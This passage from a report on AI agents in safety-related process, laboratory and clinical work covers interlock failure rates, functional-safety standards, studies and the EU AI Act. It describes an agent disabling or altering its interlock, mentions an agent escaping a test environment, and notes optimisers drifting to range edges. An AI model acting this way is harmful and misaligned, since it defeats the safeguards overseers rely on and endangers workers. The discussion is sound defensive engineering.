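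This gives 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 1 in 500, which is in the SIL 2 band. The calculation assumes that an unsafe change always causes an accident if the interlock fails, and that nothing else makes demands on it. If faulty pumps add 0.1 demands a year, the interlock must fail on no more than 1 demand in 600.

The table shows what happens to an interlock that fails on 1 demand in 500 if the assumptions about the agent are wrong.

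| What is true of the agent | Demands a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 change in 2,000 is unsafe | 0.5 | 1,000 years |
| 1 change in 1,000 is unsafe | 1 | 500 years |
| 1 change in 500 is unsafe | 2 | 250 years |
| 1 change in 2,000 is unsafe, and 5% of those also disable the interlock | 0.5 | 39 years |

The company can easily underestimate the agent's error rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measures such as the rate of unsafe actions as evidence for a safety analysis. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 change in 2,000 is unsafe, the company would need about 6,000 changes with none unsafe, which is six years of work. If the agent made no unsafe changes in a test on 1,000 past changes, it could still make three a year in use, enough to cause an accident about every 167 years.

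A better interlock can remove most of this uncertainty. If staff test the interlock once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average, so an interlock that develops one dangerous fault in 250 years is out of action for 1/500 of the time. This is good enough only if demands are rare. If the agent makes several a year, one will probably occur after a fault develops but before staff find it. An interlock that fails a quarter as often, with one dangerous fault in 1,000 years, meets the target however often the agent errs, provided that each fault causes at most one accident before someone repairs it. That rate is about one fault in 8.8 million hours, which is also in the SIL 2 range, but the one for functions in frequent use.

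None of this helps much if the agent can alter the interlock. In the last row of the table, even a perfect interlock would extend the average time between accidents only from 39 years to 40, because nearly all the accidents come from changes that disable it. The agent might raise the temperature limit to stop what it treats as a nuisance alarm, or recalibrate a sensor that the interlock also uses. It can also do this without access to the interlock, by putting a wrong limit into a maintenance plan that a technician then follows.

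Attackers have already shown that such changes are possible. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' key switches had been left in the position that allows reprogramming. The interlock for the agent's process should have a physical key kept in a locked cabinet, and a second engineer should compare the interlock's settings with the approved ones after every maintenance job.

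### What the safety standards allow

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and barely covers AI, though it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO and IEC tried to address this gap in January 2024 with TR 5469, the source of the definition of harm quoted above. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It assigns AI components to levels by role, and the examples in the right-hand column apply those levels to AI agents.

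| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety system | It decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but makes no decisions | It looks for faulty sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | It drafts the interlock's program |
| C | Can affect the safety function indirectly | It makes process changes that cause demands |
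| D | Can't affect the safety function, because of separation and controls | It writes shift reports |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, and class II can do so with additional methods. According to TR 5469, class III has no known suitable methods at any level from A1 to C, and deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III. An agent built on a commercial language model probably belongs in class III, because its behaviour has no complete specification and the company can't inspect its training.

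This is a problem for the process-change agent, because its role is level C. A practical solution is to make the safety case independent of the agent, by giving the interlock the lower fault rate calculated above and denying the agent access to the interlock's settings. The agent could then belong in level D, but this is an interpretation of the report that an assessor might reject. The report gives a sandbox, a closed software environment, as one example of separation at level D, but a physical barrier is more convincing after the OpenAI agent's escape from a test environment in July 2026.

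The levels don't measure how dangerous the whole application is, as KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* pointed out when TR 5469 was still a draft. KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation. An agent that adjusts a bakery oven and one that adjusts a chlorine plant can both be at level C, so the company still has to assess the impact of each.

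A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements to the guidance. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of its first part includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

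The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I algorithms, and class II only together with TS 22440. It excludes class III algorithms, but the hardware they run on can still have a SIL. A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer that runs an AI model with no SIL. The draft also requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. These should include an agent obtaining the interlock's password.

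The publication date is uncertain. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027, while a catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) lists September 2026. A company should check which edition is in force before writing a contract.

### Tests in laboratories and use in clinics and plants

Most of the evidence on language models in safety-related work comes from tests in which nobody could be hurt. Zhou and colleagues built LabSafety Bench, the laboratory test discussed earlier, from 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios with 3,128 open tasks. None of the tested models scored above 70%, though newer ones probably would. In a survey by the same researchers, over 30% of scientists expressed moderate to high trust in such models. Radpour interprets this trust as a reasonable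 hedge against human error, but it is one only if scientists don't assume that a procedure is safe because the model flagged no hazard.

*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated how much harm each possible action, or its omission, could cause. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test, made up 77% of the errors. A doctor who only checks whether the model's suggestions are sensible would miss most of these omissions. The best models nevertheless did better on safety than the general physicians who took the same test, so refusing to use them could also harm patients.

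Studies of deployed tools give different evidence from tests, because staff can ignore good advice and patients don't resemble test cases. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some clinicians had a tool, built with OpenAI, that reviewed their notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI took part in the study. The raters also judged written records, so better notes may explain some of the difference in errors. The tool could only warn, so the study supports using AI as a second reader but can't show how an agent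 that prescribes by itself would perform.

In industry, the best-known deployments use narrower AI than language-model agents. DeepMind described one in *Safety-first AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling and Industrial Control* (2018). Its system first recommended cooling settings to Google's operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. The system then set the cooling directly, and energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Software checked every action against the operators' limits before sending it, the local control system checked it again, and operators could take over at any time. In 2022, Yokogawa reported that its AI had controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Both cases show that AI can run equipment within fixed limits, but neither system ran long enough to provide evidence about accidents expected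 once in 1,000 years. Both systems also chose among a few numerical settings, whereas a language-model agent may be able to rewrite a procedure.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and some systems are high-risk because they are safety components. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, narrowed that term. An AI system is now a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for convenience, efficiency or optimisation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), building an AI system into a regulated product does not by itself give the system a safety function.

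A safety component is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under listed EU product law and needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if it helps to run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the European Parliament, the duties apply to stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to components embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

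The provider must then design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and able to cope with faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a tolerable failure rate, so a company that complies still has to calculate one.

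EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that an amendment now exempts machines from the AI Act's technical duties so that manufacturers don't need two assessments. Instead, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules.

These categories are narrower than safety-related work as defined here. The agent that changes a chemical process may fall outside them if the company built it for its own plant, because it is neither part of a regulated product nor used in listed infrastructure. An agent that drafts permits to work may also fall outside them. General laws on workplace safety and major accidents still apply to both agents, and the company should use the same safeguards whether or not the AI Act requires them.

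### Advice or control within limits

Many companies will prefer to have the process agent only propose changes, with an operator approving each one. This is a good way to start, since the operator's refusals show what the agent gets wrong. But the operator would see about four proposals each working day and only one unsafe proposal every two years, and people are poor at noticing anything so rare.

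If the company assumes that the operator catches 90% of unsafe changes, demands on the interlock fall to 0.05 a year, and an interlock that fails on 1 demand in 50 seems good enough because it would allow one accident every 1,000 years. If the operator catches only half, the same interlock allows one every 200 years. The company should therefore choose the interlock as if the operator caught nothing, and treat the operator's approval as extra protection.

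Once the interlock is that good, having an operator approve every change adds less safety. The agent can then make routine changes within a protected range, provided that a sensor can measure the danger, the process has a safe state, and the safety function can bring the process to that state in time. The range should be well inside the interlock's limits, because an agent that optimises output or energy use tends to move towards the edge of whatever range it is given. Larger changes still need an operator's approval.

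The company should treat every interlock activation as a near-miss. At an expected 0.5 demands a year, three or more in one year would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so a third demand that year is a good reason to suspend the agent and investigate.

The conditions often don't hold. An infusion pump can enforce a maximum dose per hour, but it can't detect that the bag contains the wrong drug. No sensor detects that a valve is missing from a permit. An agent that diagnoses, prescribes or writes permits should stay advisory, and the person who acts on its output needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent. For the technician at the pipe, that means a personal lock on each valve and a pressure test before anyone loosens a bolt.
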